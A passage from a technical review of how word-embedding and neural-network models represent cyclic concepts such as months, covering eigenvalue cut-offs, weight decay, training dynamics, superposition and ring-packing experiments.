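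At width 6, the model keeps only one of the two twice-a-year waves. The theory doesn't determine which one, because a wave that peaks in January and July reduces the error exactly as much as one that peaks in February and August. In real text the tie is rarely exact, and if the full table has an imbalance like the one in Storan and colleagues' month table, several other modes could rank between the two waves of a pair.

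Removing the attribute with eigenvalue 0.15 while keeping the width at 6 moves the twice-a-year pair up to fifth and sixth place. The season then has four dimensions again, although the months' kernel has not changed. Conversely, a new attribute with eigenvalue 0.09 would reduce the season from four dimensions to three in a seven-dimensional embedding.

The effect is larger if few words are seasonal. If only a tenth of the vocabulary has a time of year and the attributes still affect every word, the seasonal eigenvalues drop to 0.030, 0.008 and 0.004, below those of all five attributes. At width 5 the months then have no seasonal dimensions and sit on a single point, even though the month block still contains the complete calendar. We therefore can't predict the number of dimensions from the month block alone unless the width is effectively unlimited.

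Real rankings of modes also contain noise. The eigenvalues of Wikipedia's M\* form a dense mass around zero with a fairly sharp edge, and Karkada and colleagues suggest that the many eigenvalues beyond the edge represent meaning. Once an embedding is wide enough to reach the mass, the dimensions it gains mostly have no clear interpretation. In the 2025 paper by Karkada and colleagues, the words closest to the hundredth component of the simplified model included "doctor", "bar", "disc" and "oregon". A weak seasonal wave inside the mass would be spread thinly over many dimensions, because modes with nearly equal eigenvalues mix easily. The wave would therefore appear gradually in the embeddings of the months as the width increased.

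Analogies give some indirect evidence of how meaning is distributed along the spectrum. Korchinski and colleagues report that the parallelograms behind analogies already appear in the top eigenvectors, then strengthen and level off as the embedding includes more eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues found that the direction for a relation such as "went" to "going" depends mainly on a few strong modes, and that its strength relative to the noise first rose and then fell as the embedding grew wider. If seasons behave similarly, the months' first few dimensions should be much more reliable than their later ones.

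### Modes with negative eigenvalues

Single-embedding models can't represent negative modes, so they can have more dimensions than modes they can represent. The 2025 paper's table had 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues, far more than its 200-dimensional embeddings could use, but a model of width 5,000 would have left 205 dimensions unused.

Models with separate neighbour embeddings rank modes by absolute value, so negative modes also compete for the available dimensions. If the worked example also contained modes at −0.20 and −0.09, a single-embedding model would still give the season four dimensions at width 7. A model with neighbour embeddings would give it only two at width 7 and would need width 9 to give it four.

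Karkada and colleagues point out that the logarithm in PMI can also give the season negative eigenvalues of its own when the seasonal profile is strong. The simplest strong profile is g(t) = cos t, where a word is twice as common as average at its peak and absent half a year later. The overlap K̃ is then half the cosine of the separation, which contains only the once-a-year wave. But log(1 + K̃) contains every frequency, and its first three coefficients are 0.268, −0.036 and 0.006.

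A single-embedding model trained on this text learns the circle but does not learn the twice-a-year pair, and the next pair it can use has frequency three. A sufficiently wide model with neighbour embeddings includes the twice-a-year pair, so its months form a saddle. No word in the example has two peaks a year, and the saddle comes entirely from the logarithm.

Negative modes also mean that other words affect the months even at unlimited width. With separate neighbour embeddings, the dot products between the words' own embeddings reproduce |M\*|, the matrix absolute value of M\*, in which every negative eigenvalue has become positive. To find the months' block of |M\*|, we need the eigenmodes of the entire vocabulary, because changing the signs in the month block alone gives a different answer. Karkada and colleagues fitted their kernels to the block of M\* instead. They think this is why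 their predictions usually miss the overall size of the modes, although they match the frequencies and relative sizes.

The result also depends on how training begins. If we stretch one coordinate of every word embedding and shrink the same coordinate of every neighbour embedding by the same factor, the scores do not change. The loss therefore determines the word embeddings only up to a linear transformation. The paper removes this freedom by assuming that the word and neighbour embeddings start out as rotated copies of each other. Without that assumption, the number of independent directions is still well defined, but each direction's share of the variance can take almost any value.

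### Unequal weights on word pairs

The ranking so far assumes that errors on all word pairs are weighted equally. Karkada and colleagues also solved the case in which each pair's weight is the product of two word weights, gᵢgⱼ. The ranking then uses the eigenmodes of a modified table with entries √(gᵢgⱼ) · M\*(i, j). If every seasonal word had half the weight of the others and the eigenvalues of the competing modes stayed the same, the seasonal eigenvalues would halve to 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02. At width 7, the season would have two dimensions instead of four. A concept with rare words could lose dimensions in this way even if its words co-occur in the same pattern as those of a common concept.

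For weights that are not such products, finding the best approximation is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

Word2vec's own weights are fairly unequal. It randomly discards occurrences of very common words, and would keep only 16 per cent of those of a word that makes up 5 per cent of the text. But its formula keeps every occurrence of any word below about 0.26 per cent of the text, so among those words the more common ones still account for more training pairs. Karkada and colleagues defend the equal-weight assumption by pointing to the close match between their simplified model and word2vec, although word2vec's modes mix slightly during training. That match supports the ranking of the strong modes they compared, but it is weaker evidence for the rank of a weak mode near the cut-off, where a modest change of weight could reverse the order.

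### Limited training time

A model can also lack a mode because training stopped too early. Karkada and colleagues give a formula for the S-shaped growth of each mode. If its strength, meaning its contribution to the embeddings' spread, starts at u₀, then after time t it is

u(t) = λ / [1 + (λ/u₀ − 1) · e^(−λt)]

The steep part of the curve comes at about t = (1/λ) · log(λ/u₀).

If every mode in the worked example starts at one millionth, the once-a-year pair rises at about time 42, in the units of this formula, the twice-a-year pair at 141 and the three-times-a-year pair at 265. At time 100, the circle is complete, but the twice-a-year pair has reached only 4 per cent of its final strength. The months have four substantial dimensions by time 200 and six by 350. These figures assume that the embedding is wide enough for all eleven modes.

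Similar growth curves appeared in earlier studies of linear networks, including *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) and *Implicit regularization of discrete gradient dynamics in linear neural networks* by Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019). The 2018 paper also found that a linear model trained on artificial data from a repeating lattice arranges its internal representations in a circle. Those results needed assumptions about the inputs or starting weights that Karkada and colleagues avoid, though their argument for random starting weights is a derivation, not yet a full proof.

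They conclude that comparing the final embeddings of models of increasing width is equivalent to following one sufficiently large model through training. The same modes appear in the same order in both. But removing a competing attribute, such as the 0.15 attribute, makes room for another mode only when the width is fixed. At a fixed training time, removing it doesn't affect the season, because each mode grows independently as long as there is room for it. Modes with equal eigenvalues also grow at about the same time, so stopping early doesn't split a pair cleanly, whereas limiting the width can.

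Training time depends on the absolute size of the eigenvalues, whereas the cut-off set by embedding width depends only on their ranking and wouldn't change if they all doubled. Under the formula above, doubling an eigenvalue roughly halves the time its mode takes to appear, so a concept shared by more words gets its dimensions sooner even if its rank doesn't change.

Some weightings remove this cut-off. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* describes a weighted model of next-word prediction in which all the modes grow together, so stopping training early would leave every mode weaker instead of keeping only the strong ones.

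A model may also favour strong modes without any of these limits. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks to memorise which points of a graph are connected. The networks learned embeddings that reflected the overall shape of the graph, even when width did not force them to. They could have given each point an arbitrary embedding, nearly perpendicular to all the others, and stored the connections in a separate weight matrix. A language model that treated the months that way would spread them almost evenly over eleven dimensions, whatever their co-occurrence eigenvalues.

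In a simple two-layer model, the researchers traced this to a bias towards the top eigenvectors that comes from minimising the usual prediction loss. They left the explanation for deeper networks open, and found that transformers (the architecture behind most language models) have a weaker geometry than the two-layer model. So a wide language model might still give the months only a few substantial dimensions, but the eigenvalue theory doesn't yet predict how few.

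### Weight decay

*Weight decay* is a penalty on large weights during training. Karkada and colleagues trained their models without it, but we can derive its effect from their loss. Add a penalty of 2γ times the squared length of every embedding, where γ controls its strength:

sum over all pairs of (wᵢ · wⱼ − M\*(i, j))² + 2γ · (sum over all words of wᵢ · wᵢ)

The penalty involves only the dot product of each word with itself, which is a diagonal entry of the table of dot products. For a diagonal entry x with target M, completing the square gives

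(x − M)² + 2γx = (x − (M − γ))² + a constant

The model therefore solves the original problem with γ subtracted from every diagonal entry of M\*. This lowers every eigenvalue by γ and leaves the eigenvectors alone. Any mode that falls below zero disappears, because a single-embedding model can't represent it. The strength that the model learns for each mode it has room for is

max(λ − γ, 0)

If neighbours have separate embeddings and the same total penalty is split equally between the two lists, the formula is the same except that |λ| replaces λ.

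If γ is 0.07 in the worked example, seven modes survive, and four of them are seasonal. The season has four dimensions at width 7 and still has four at width 700. Without weight decay, a wide enough embedding would include every positive mode, so a count that levels off as width increases suggests weight decay or another limit besides width. However, a long run of non-seasonal modes in the ranking also produces a plateau. Removing the 0.15 attribute helps distinguish the two causes. If the plateau is due to weight decay, the season still has four dimensions, but if it is due to non-seasonal modes, the next seasonal mode appears at a smaller width.

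Weight decay also changes the relative strength of the modes that remain. The once-a-year pair drops from 0.30 to 0.23, a loss of about a quarter, whereas the twice-a-year pair drops from 0.08 to 0.01, a loss of almost nine-tenths. The once-a-year pair's share of the seasonal variance therefore rises from 79 to 96 per cent. A researcher who counts the dimensions needed for 95 per cent of the variance would report two, although the embeddings still occupy four.

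The surviving weak modes also take longer to learn, because γ slows their growth as well as reducing their final strength. The growth formula still applies, with λ − γ in place of λ. For the twice-a-year pair, that lowers the growth rate from 0.08 to 0.01 and delays its rise from time 141 to about time 920. If training stopped at time 500, the model would have only the circle, even though its width and weight decay both allow the saddle.

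## Theory: nonlinear networks that pack features more tightly

The eigenvalue cut-off depends on the Eckart–Young theorem, in which every departure from the target table is an error. A network with a nonlinear output can leave some of these departures uncorrected without increasing its loss.

Suppose a network must use two numbers to store which of the twelve months is present, then produce twelve outputs, with 1 for that month and 0 for the rest. The target is the identity matrix, whose twelve eigenvalues all equal 1. A linear network with two dimensions can keep only two of those twelve modes, but a network with a ReLU can produce all twelve outputs exactly. It can place the months 30° apart on a circle of radius 2.73. The dot product of a month with itself is then 7.46, with its neighbours 6.46, and with all other months less. Subtracting 6.46 from each dot product and setting negative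 results to zero leaves an output of exactly 1 for the correct month and 0 for the rest.

The trick fails when two months are present. If the input contains January and March, their outputs both rise to 4.7, but February's rises to 6.5. Six dimensions make the scheme safer because the months can form six opposite pairs. January pushes July's output below zero, the ReLU sets it to zero, and errors occur only when both members of a pair are present. *Superposition* therefore works best when features are *sparse*, meaning rarely active. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) describes the ReLU in such a network as an error-correction mechanism. Both arrangements would work just as well with the months in any other order.

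### Fractions of a dimension

The modern account of this packing goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its networks compress a list of features x into a smaller layer and rebuild it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where column wᵢ of W is the embedding of feature i and b is a list of adjustable offsets. The features are independent, and each is zero most of the time. When one feature is active at full strength and all features matter equally, the total error over the possible choices of that feature is

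sum over i of (1 − ReLU(wᵢ · wᵢ + bᵢ))² + sum over i ≠ j of ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second measures *interference*, the effect of one feature on another's output. Any overlap between two embeddings would add to the second sum without the ReLU, but the ReLU removes the contribution of negative overlaps, and a negative offset also removes that of small positive ones.

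The paper's networks stored more features as the features became sparser. Given five dense features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon.

To measure how much room each feature receives, the paper defined its *dimensionality*:

Dᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / sum over all j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

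A feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon has 2/5. In an efficient packing, the dimensionalities of all features add up to the number of dimensions available. When the researchers packed 400 features into 30 dimensions, the average dimensionality stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. They suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model.

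The measure has a simple meaning for a cyclic concept. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, rewrote it in terms of eigenvalues. If the months are perfectly symmetric and overlap with no other features, their twelve fractions add up to

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

This is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions that *Context Is King* measured for weekdays. In a flat circle, each month has 1/6 of a dimension, for a total of 2. In the earlier example of an exponential kernel with σ = 1, each month has 0.40 of a dimension, for a total of 4.8, although the months span eleven dimensions.

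Ivanov and colleagues also proved that when the toy model's features use all the available capacity, each feature lies within a set of directions that share one eigenvalue. If the months were packed this way, separately from other features, they would have the same spread in every direction they occupied. Under the eigenvalue account, the months would instead form a large once-a-year circle with smaller circles at right angles to it.

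### Marginal returns

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) called the same fraction *capacity* and showed that its total over all features cannot exceed the width. If more capacity for a feature always reduces the loss, the best allocation uses all the capacity available. A little more capacity must then reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions, because otherwise the network could improve by moving capacity from one to another. A feature receives a full dimension if extra capacity for it always reduces the loss by more than this common amount, and nothing if it always reduces the loss by less.

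A network does better to split a dimension between two features when the first half of the dimension helps a feature more than the second half does, and to give one feature the whole dimension when the second half helps more.

The researchers solved this exactly for a small network that squares its hidden values and adds them up to estimate a weighted sum of squared features. The answer depends on the *kurtosis* k, a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values, which increases with sparsity. For k above 3, a feature of importance vᵢ receives

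Cᵢ = [(k − 1)/(k − 3)] · vᵢ/μ − 2/(k − 3)

where values below 0 become 0, values above 1 become 1, and μ takes whatever value makes the total equal the width. Take three features with importances 1, 0.8 and 0.4, and a width of 2. If each is active a fifth of the time, with values spread evenly around zero, k is 9. The features then receive 1, 0.78 and 0.22 dimensions. If k is below 3, the first two receive a dimension each and the third receives none.

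The eigenvalue cut-off is also all-or-nothing, because including a mode in a linear embedding model removes the same amount of error whichever other modes the model includes. On this view, the two accounts share a principle but differ on whether a network gains by splitting a dimension.

The formula does not carry over to language models. It assumes independent features, and the geometry varies even among toy models. Scherlis and colleagues' network put all the features that shared dimensions into one large group, whereas the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* tended to form many small groups perpendicular to each other.

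### Overlap that helps

Months are correlated features, because a text that mentions January is more likely to mention February. *Toy Models of Superposition* included early experiments on such correlations. Its networks made correlated features perpendicular if there was room and placed them side by side if there was not. With even less room, the networks merged the features into their principal component. When three pairs of features had to fit into two dimensions, all six stayed distinct if they were active less than about 5 per cent of the time, and every pair merged if they were active more than about a quarter of the time. The paper concluded that superposition and principal components trade off against each other, but it had no theory of where the balance lies.

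Prieto and colleagues changed this picture by showing that interference between correlated features can be useful. In a linear network that compresses and rebuilds its input, the output for a feature of strength fᵢ is |wᵢ|²fᵢ plus the interference from the others. If the data vary in no more dimensions than the layer has, the rebuilt values are exact, so the interference must equal

(1 − |wᵢ|²) · fᵢ

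Overlaps with the other features' vectors supply exactly the part of a feature's value that its own short vector leaves out. For example, if month data varied in only two dimensions, each month's vector would have a squared length of 1/6, and overlaps with the other months' vectors would supply the remaining five-sixths of its value. Real data fit this description only roughly, so a nonlinear network can get most of the signal from helpful overlap and use a ReLU to remove the remaining errors.

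The researchers found both mechanisms in a ReLU network trained to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when that was the only word in the input, but the other words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative offset suppressed the false signal.

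Weight decay favours helpful overlap because it needs shorter embeddings. When a linear network projects its input onto m dimensions, the squared lengths of its embeddings add up to m. Filtering interference with a ReLU takes embeddings of about unit length, so their squared lengths add up to about the number of features. For the months, this sum is 2 for the linear network's flat circle, 12 for opposite pairs, and 90 for the perfect two-dimensional code at the start of this section. A nonlinear network with strong weight decay may therefore end up with much the same modes as a linear one. Prieto and colleagues have no complete rule for when each mechanism dominates.

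Two linear models can keep the same modes but divide the variance among them differently. The projection gives every mode it keeps the same strength, so in a four-dimensional network for the months alone, the once-a-year and twice-a-year pairs would each account for half the variance. An embedding model like word2vec scales each mode by its eigenvalue, which gives the once-a-year pair 78 per cent of the four-dimensional variance in the exponential example.

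Correlations also complicate the use of capacity as a measure of how well a network can read a feature. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026), which uses capacity to study how networks lose old knowledge, states that a perfect linear readout requires a feature to be perpendicular to all others. This is too strict even for independent features. Two features with overlapping directions in a plane can be read exactly if each readout is perpendicular to the other feature. A crowded layer usually has no room for such readouts, but correlated features may not need them. In the Wikipedia network, a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two months were perpendicular.

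An ordered shape may also have sources other than co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that signal the presence of an item from *value-coding* features, which carry a quantity that the network needs for a calculation. They trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities. They used each pair only once so that the data contained no correlations between cities, but the embeddings still contained a map of them.

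### Ripples in a ring

Gurnee and colleagues also start from the requirements of a calculation, which in their case must keep nearby character counts distinct. A single line does this badly because spacing 150 counts along a ray from the origin would make the largest vectors very long. Language models also rescale their internal vectors to a standard length, which would squeeze the counts together again. On a curve, the vectors can all have similar lengths.

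The researchers' idealised version is a ring of unit vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. Real character counts have ends, a complication the ring avoids. The table of desired similarities is circulant, like the month block, so the best embedding with fewer dimensions than points again keeps only the strongest Fourier modes.

A narrow peak needs many frequencies. Dropping the high ones widens the peak and leaves ripples on either side of it, an effect that signal engineers call *ringing*. The paper shows it for a ring approximated in five dimensions. The same calculation for a ring of twelve months, with a desired similarity of 0.5 between neighbours, gives these values:

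| Months apart | Desired similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.15 |

January is now more similar to July than to April. One of the five dimensions holds the constant pattern and the other four hold the once-a-year and twice-a-year pairs, so the months' subspace dimension is four.

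This arrangement also helps with calculation, because a single linear map can slide the whole curve along itself. Rotating the once-a-year plane by 30° and the twice-a-year plane by 60° moves every month onto the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar movement to compare the current character count with the line width. An embedding with only one of the two twice-a-year waves would not allow the rotation between months, so a network can benefit from keeping both waves in each pair.

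The researchers also simulated packing as a physical process. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and gave them a circular order. Each point attracted the six points on either side of it in that order and repelled all the others. After every step, the simulation moved the points back onto the sphere. The points settled into a rippled loop, and the similarities between them showed the same kind of ringing. In three dimensions, the loop resembled the seam of a baseball.

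Adding dimensions or narrowing the zone of attraction made the loop more curved and increased the ringing. With extra dimensions, repulsion can push distant points further apart. With a narrower zone, each point attracts fewer neighbours, so the loop can bend more sharply. As the number of points grows and the zone narrows, the loop approaches a curve that fills the available space. The points sometimes got stuck in a poor arrangement, but widening the zone and then narrowing it again usually fixed this.

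In both the simulation and the Fourier calculation, the researchers choose the number of dimensions. The model explains why a curve ripples once it has five or six dimensions, but it does not predict that character counts receive six.

### Same shapes from different causes

| Account | What determines the arrangement | Effect of more dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of co-occurrence | How often words appear together in text | Weaker modes join the existing ones |
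| Packing of independent features | How sparse and how important the features are | Features share less, and the whole arrangement can change |
| Ring packing | How similar the network needs items to be | Higher frequencies sharpen the peak and make the ripples finer |

Of these explanations, only the packing of independent features doesn't explain why the months appear in calendar order. The Fourier calculation for the ring is mathematically the same as the eigenvalue account, except that it uses desired similarity instead of co-occurrence. A saddle or baseball-seam shape in a plot therefore fits either explanation.

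The relative sizes of the waves are more informative. The ring of months in the table above and the exponential example both have four dimensions if we subtract the average and keep the two strongest pairs. But the once-a-year pair holds 55 per cent of the variance in the ring and 78 per cent in the exponential example. In the ring, similarity is lowest between months four apart, at −0.50, and rises to −0.11 between opposite months. In the exponential example, opposite months have a similarity of −0.55, which is close to the lowest value. Text with a narrower co-occurrence kernel could produce the same values as the ring, so a fair test has to measure the kernel separately.

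Character counts are harder to explain with the eigenvalue account than months are. "January" has its own row in the co-occurrence table, but "42 characters into the line" does not, so the model must compute the count from the lengths of earlier words. To explain the curve through text statistics, the account would need a different table, perhaps one relating counts to the words that follow.

Under ring packing, if a network had to make finer distinctions between items while the text stayed the same, the peak should narrow and the high frequencies should become stronger. A theory of ring packing could also use Scherlis and colleagues' rule to predict the number of dimensions. A concept would gain pairs of waves until another pair reduced the loss by less than giving the same two dimensions to other features would. Applying the rule to character counts would require an estimate of how much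 each confusion between nearby counts raises the model's loss.

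## Experiments that vary width, regularisation or text statistics

Prieto and colleagues varied only the width of their twelve-feature networks between runs. The networks are *autoencoders*, which compress an input into a few numbers and then rebuild it. Each input lists which of the twelve months an artificial document mentions. To make each document, the researchers picked a month on the calendar circle, shifted its position slightly at random and then included each month with a probability that falls with distance from that position. With the default settings in the paper's appendix, the probability is 95 per cent for the chosen month, 91 per cent for each of its neighbours, 62 per cent two months away, 12 per cent three months away and 1 per cent or less beyond that. Documents mention 4.3 months on average.

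From these settings we can calculate the eigenvalues of the months' covariance matrix, which records how the months vary together across documents. They are about 0.90 for each once-a-year pattern, 0.16 for each twice-a-year pattern, and between 0.08 and 0.09 for everything else. The circle dominates, and the paper describes the correlations as two-dimensional, but the random draw for each month adds about 0.08 to every eigenvalue. A linear network that can represent six modes therefore uses two of its dimensions mostly for noise.

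### Why the ReLU network abandons the circle at width six

Opposite pairs cause errors only when both months are present, which is rare in these documents. January and July appear together in about 0.5 per cent of them, compared with the 13 per cent expected if months appeared independently. However, fewer than six dimensions cannot fit all six pairs.

The table compares the squared error per document for the two arrangements. Below width six, the pairs column assumes that the network leaves out the remaining months and always outputs their average. Above six, some months get their own dimension.

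| Width | Strongest modes, no ReLU | Opposite pairs, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

The calculated change comes at five or six dimensions, and the trained networks changed at six. The two errors are close at width five, and a ReLU network that keeps the circle can also reduce some of the circle's errors, which the first column does not account for.

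The paper shows the dot products between embeddings but gives no dimension counts. For the idealised arrangements, though, we can derive the dimension, the mode count and the main circle's share of the variance. At width six, these are the same for both networks: six dimensions, three frequencies, and a third of the variance in the once-a-year pair. They don't reveal that the networks keep different frequencies. The linear network keeps the once-a-year and twice-a-year waves, with three and four times a year almost tied for the last place. The other network arranges the months in opposite pairs, so every pattern must change sign after half a year. This leaves only the odd frequencies, one, three and five, and removes the saddle.

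The experiment can't show how many dimensions the months would receive in a larger vocabulary, because the network represents only the twelve months and they occupy whatever width the researchers provide. It is also a poor test of whether strong modes keep their proportions as width grows, because even a linear autoencoder gives equal strength to all the modes it keeps. In that autoencoder, the once-a-year share falls from 100 per cent at width two to 18 per cent at width twelve, where the months are also perpendicular.

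The arrangement changes in the same way for other shapes. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the circle with a figure of eight or a sphere, the linear and ReLU networks had similar dot products at widths two and three but different ones at larger widths, such as eight.

### The cost of long embeddings

Weight decay can make projection onto six modes better than opposite pairs at width six. The squared lengths of the embeddings add up to 12 for the pairs and 6 for the projection. With a penalty of γ times this total and γ = 0.02, the loss is 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30 for the pairs and 0.47 + 0.12 = 0.59 for the projection. With γ = 0.1, the loss is 1.26 for the pairs and 1.07 for the projection. The two losses are equal at a γ of about 0.07, and this value hardly changes if the embeddings can shrink to their best length under the penalty.

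The twice-a-year wave in the months then returns, although neither the width nor the text has changed. Prieto and colleagues' evidence for the effect of weight decay comes instead from their networks trained on real text, and it concerns clusters of related words. They did not report how many dimensions the months had with and without weight decay.

### Months among 10,000 words

For real text, the researchers used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed common words such as prepositions, kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest, and joined every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into one sample. Each sample records which words are present, but not their order or how often each appears. The researchers trained networks with widths from 200 to 1,000 on 1.6 million samples.

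At width 200, the embeddings formed clear groups such as verbs, names and sports. By width 800 the groups had weakened, and weight decay restored them. The researchers judged this from UMAP plots, which show high-dimensional points in two dimensions and are designed to keep close neighbours together. These plots can show that related words cluster, but not how many dimensions they occupy.

At width 1,000, the months still formed a circle in the first two principal components of their embeddings. The same analysis of the raw data, without a network, also produced a circle. The third component of the trained embeddings held an undulation, so the months had at least three dimensions. They may have had more, but the paper doesn't give the variance along each component.

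A comparison of the months with Roman numerals comes closer to measuring how width changes a concept's geometry. The measure was the square root of the summed squared dot products between different members of each group, either the months or the first ten numerals. A value of zero means all the members are perpendicular. Both groups were in order at small widths. As width increased, the months became perpendicular while the numerals still formed an ordered shape. Perpendicular months of similar length spread over all eleven dimensions, so width changed how many dimensions the months occupied and each dimension's share while the text stayed fixed.

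It is harder to say why the months changed first. They are more common than Roman numerals, so errors on them add more to the loss, but the two groups also have different correlations. The paper isn't fully consistent about the order. In the main text, the months lose their structure earlier, but in the caption of an appendix figure on word frequency, they keep it longer. The main text fits the rest of the argument better, since a network that gives a common word more capacity has room to make it perpendicular to others.

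Frequency also affected which words a linear decoder could recover. At width 800, the decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, and another 4,073 words reached that level only with the ReLU. More than half the vocabulary fell in neither group. Words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still clustered by meaning, so an orderly shape is weak evidence that a network has stored the words in it accurately.

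The researchers also changed the text statistics by joining more lines into each sample. With larger samples, fewer principal components accounted for 95 per cent of the data's variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. The component count covers the whole vocabulary, so we don't know whether the count for the months alone fell. Larger samples also contain more words at once, which makes overlap between embeddings harder for a ReLU to filter. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the stronger correlations.

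A small transformer with a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 16,000 also learned a circle of months. It was trained to predict which words had appeared so far, so this experiment changed the architecture but kept an objective based on words appearing together. Another replication, using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with ten records per sample, again found semantic clusters and a circle. The circle is labelled as months in the paper's text but as weekdays in the figure caption.

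### Erasing the months from each other's company

Changing the sample size alters thousands of correlations at once. Karkada and colleagues (2026) made a much narrower change. In the co-occurrence table for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, they set the frequency of every month–month pair to the value expected by chance. This makes the months' own block of M\* zero, including its diagonal. Deleting every sentence with two months in it would be less selective, because it would also change how often months appear near other words.

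The researchers then computed embeddings of width 1,000 directly from the eigenvectors. The months again formed a circle in the right order, with May left out of the principal component analysis. The dot products between the month embeddings closely matched the original co-occurrences, including the entries they had erased. This agrees with their seasonal model, in which the circle depends on many words besides the months.

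The matching dot products are stronger evidence than the circle, because they mean the relative strengths of the months' modes must also have largely returned. The paper doesn't report those strengths separately, or how many dimensions the months occupied before and after. The embeddings were calculated directly, so differences in training time or weight decay can't explain the result.

The role of width is less clear. The researchers present the result as robustness at a moderate width, but a zero block does not force the months' embeddings to zero even at full width. For example, a table with one month and the word "ski", where each has a 0 with itself and a 1 with the other, has eigenvalues 1 and −1. A model with one embedding per word can keep only the positive mode, so the month's dot product with itself becomes 0.5. With separate neighbour embeddings, it becomes 1. The month's entry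 with itself in the original table is 0 because the positive and negative modes cancel, and neither kind of embedding preserves that cancellation.

With the full vocabulary, too, a full-width embedding will still place the months away from the origin if they co-occur with any other words more or less than chance predicts. Removing the months' shared sentences and limiting the width are therefore separate changes, and we can't tell from the return of the circle at width 1,000 whether limiting the width was necessary. We could find out by repeating the calculation at a range of widths, with and without the negative modes.

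### Which other words bring the circle back

To find out how much the arrangement of the months depends on other words, Karkada and colleagues built a much smaller table from the twelve months and ten seasonal words, with all month–month pairs still at chance. The months formed a circle in the right order, this time with May included. When seventeen number words, from "one" to "seventeen", replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. The number words' co-occurrence with the months does not vary over the year. The number of words can't explain the different result, because there were more number words than seasonal ones.

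The researchers also scored the whole vocabulary for seasonality. They measured each word's affinity with the twelve month embeddings, treated the affinities as arrows pointing in the twelve calendar directions and added the arrows. A long total arrow means the word is strongly seasonal, and its direction gives the time of year. The hundred words with the longest total arrows produced a very accurate reconstruction of the months.

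The error is the mismatch that remains after the best alignment of the reconstructed shape with the original. With seasonal words, it fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of words, so four times as many words halved the error. Averages of noisy measurements improve at the same rate, which suggests that each word adds separate, imperfect information about the calendar. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly, and it stayed higher.

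The choice of words is somewhat circular, because the seasonality score uses the order of the months that the test then recovers. The result shows that the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to rebuild the circle. The random words were not selected this way, so their slower improvement is better evidence that this information is widely spread.

The number of helper words also limits the number of dimensions, although the paper doesn't discuss this. With the month block at zero, the months differ only in their co-occurrence with the helpers. One helper can place the months only along a line, two can at most spread them over a plane, and ten can give them at most ten dimensions. The months therefore need at least two helpers to form a circle and at least four to also include the full twice-a-year pair. So in this small table, the same twelve words with the same entries among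 themselves can have anywhere from zero to eleven dimensions, depending on the helper words.

### Memorising a ring

In text, the effect of width is hard to separate from the effects of thousands of other words. Noroozizadeh and colleagues avoided this problem by using small graphs, where the network is given a point and must name one linked to it. One graph was a ring of 15 points, a cyclic concept in which only immediate neighbours co-occur.

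Their simplest model follows Node2Vec, a method closely resembling word2vec that embeds the points of a graph. Each point has one embedding, and the model converts the dot products between embeddings into probabilities. It trains with *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for language models, which penalises low probabilities for correct answers. The width was 100, far more than 15 points need, and the researchers used no weight decay.

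The model nonetheless placed the ring in only two dimensions. These correspond to the top eigenvectors of the graph's *Laplacian*, a matrix built from its links. On a ring, the eigenvectors are Fourier modes, and the top ones, apart from the constant pattern, have the lowest frequencies.

Two dimensions are fewer than the eigenvalue account predicts. For this ring, M\* is 1.53 for neighbours and −2 for every other pair, including each point with itself. Its positive eigenvalues are 6.45, 4.72 and 2.18, for waves that go round once, twice and three times, with two patterns for each. A squared-error model with one embedding per point and no limit on dimensions would therefore use six dimensions, with 48 per cent of the variance in the two patterns that go round once. The Node2Vec model had essentially all of its variance in those two.

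Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe how this happens during training. The faster waves fade from the embeddings, and the slow ones that remain settle at a constant strength. They have only a partial proof and leave open why the model converges to so few eigenvectors.

For a ring, a short calculation can check the end point if each point counts among its own possible answers. A point's score with itself is its squared length, and no other point on the circle can score higher. On the best circle, which has a squared radius of about 6.1, the model therefore gives 40 per cent of the probability to the point itself and 24 per cent to each neighbour, although the training data give each neighbour 50 per cent. Adding a little of the twice-round wave would raise the point's own score more than its neighbours' scores and increase the loss, and adding any of the other waves would be worse still. Because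 the loss is a convex function of the scores, an arrangement that no small addition can improve is the best possible one.

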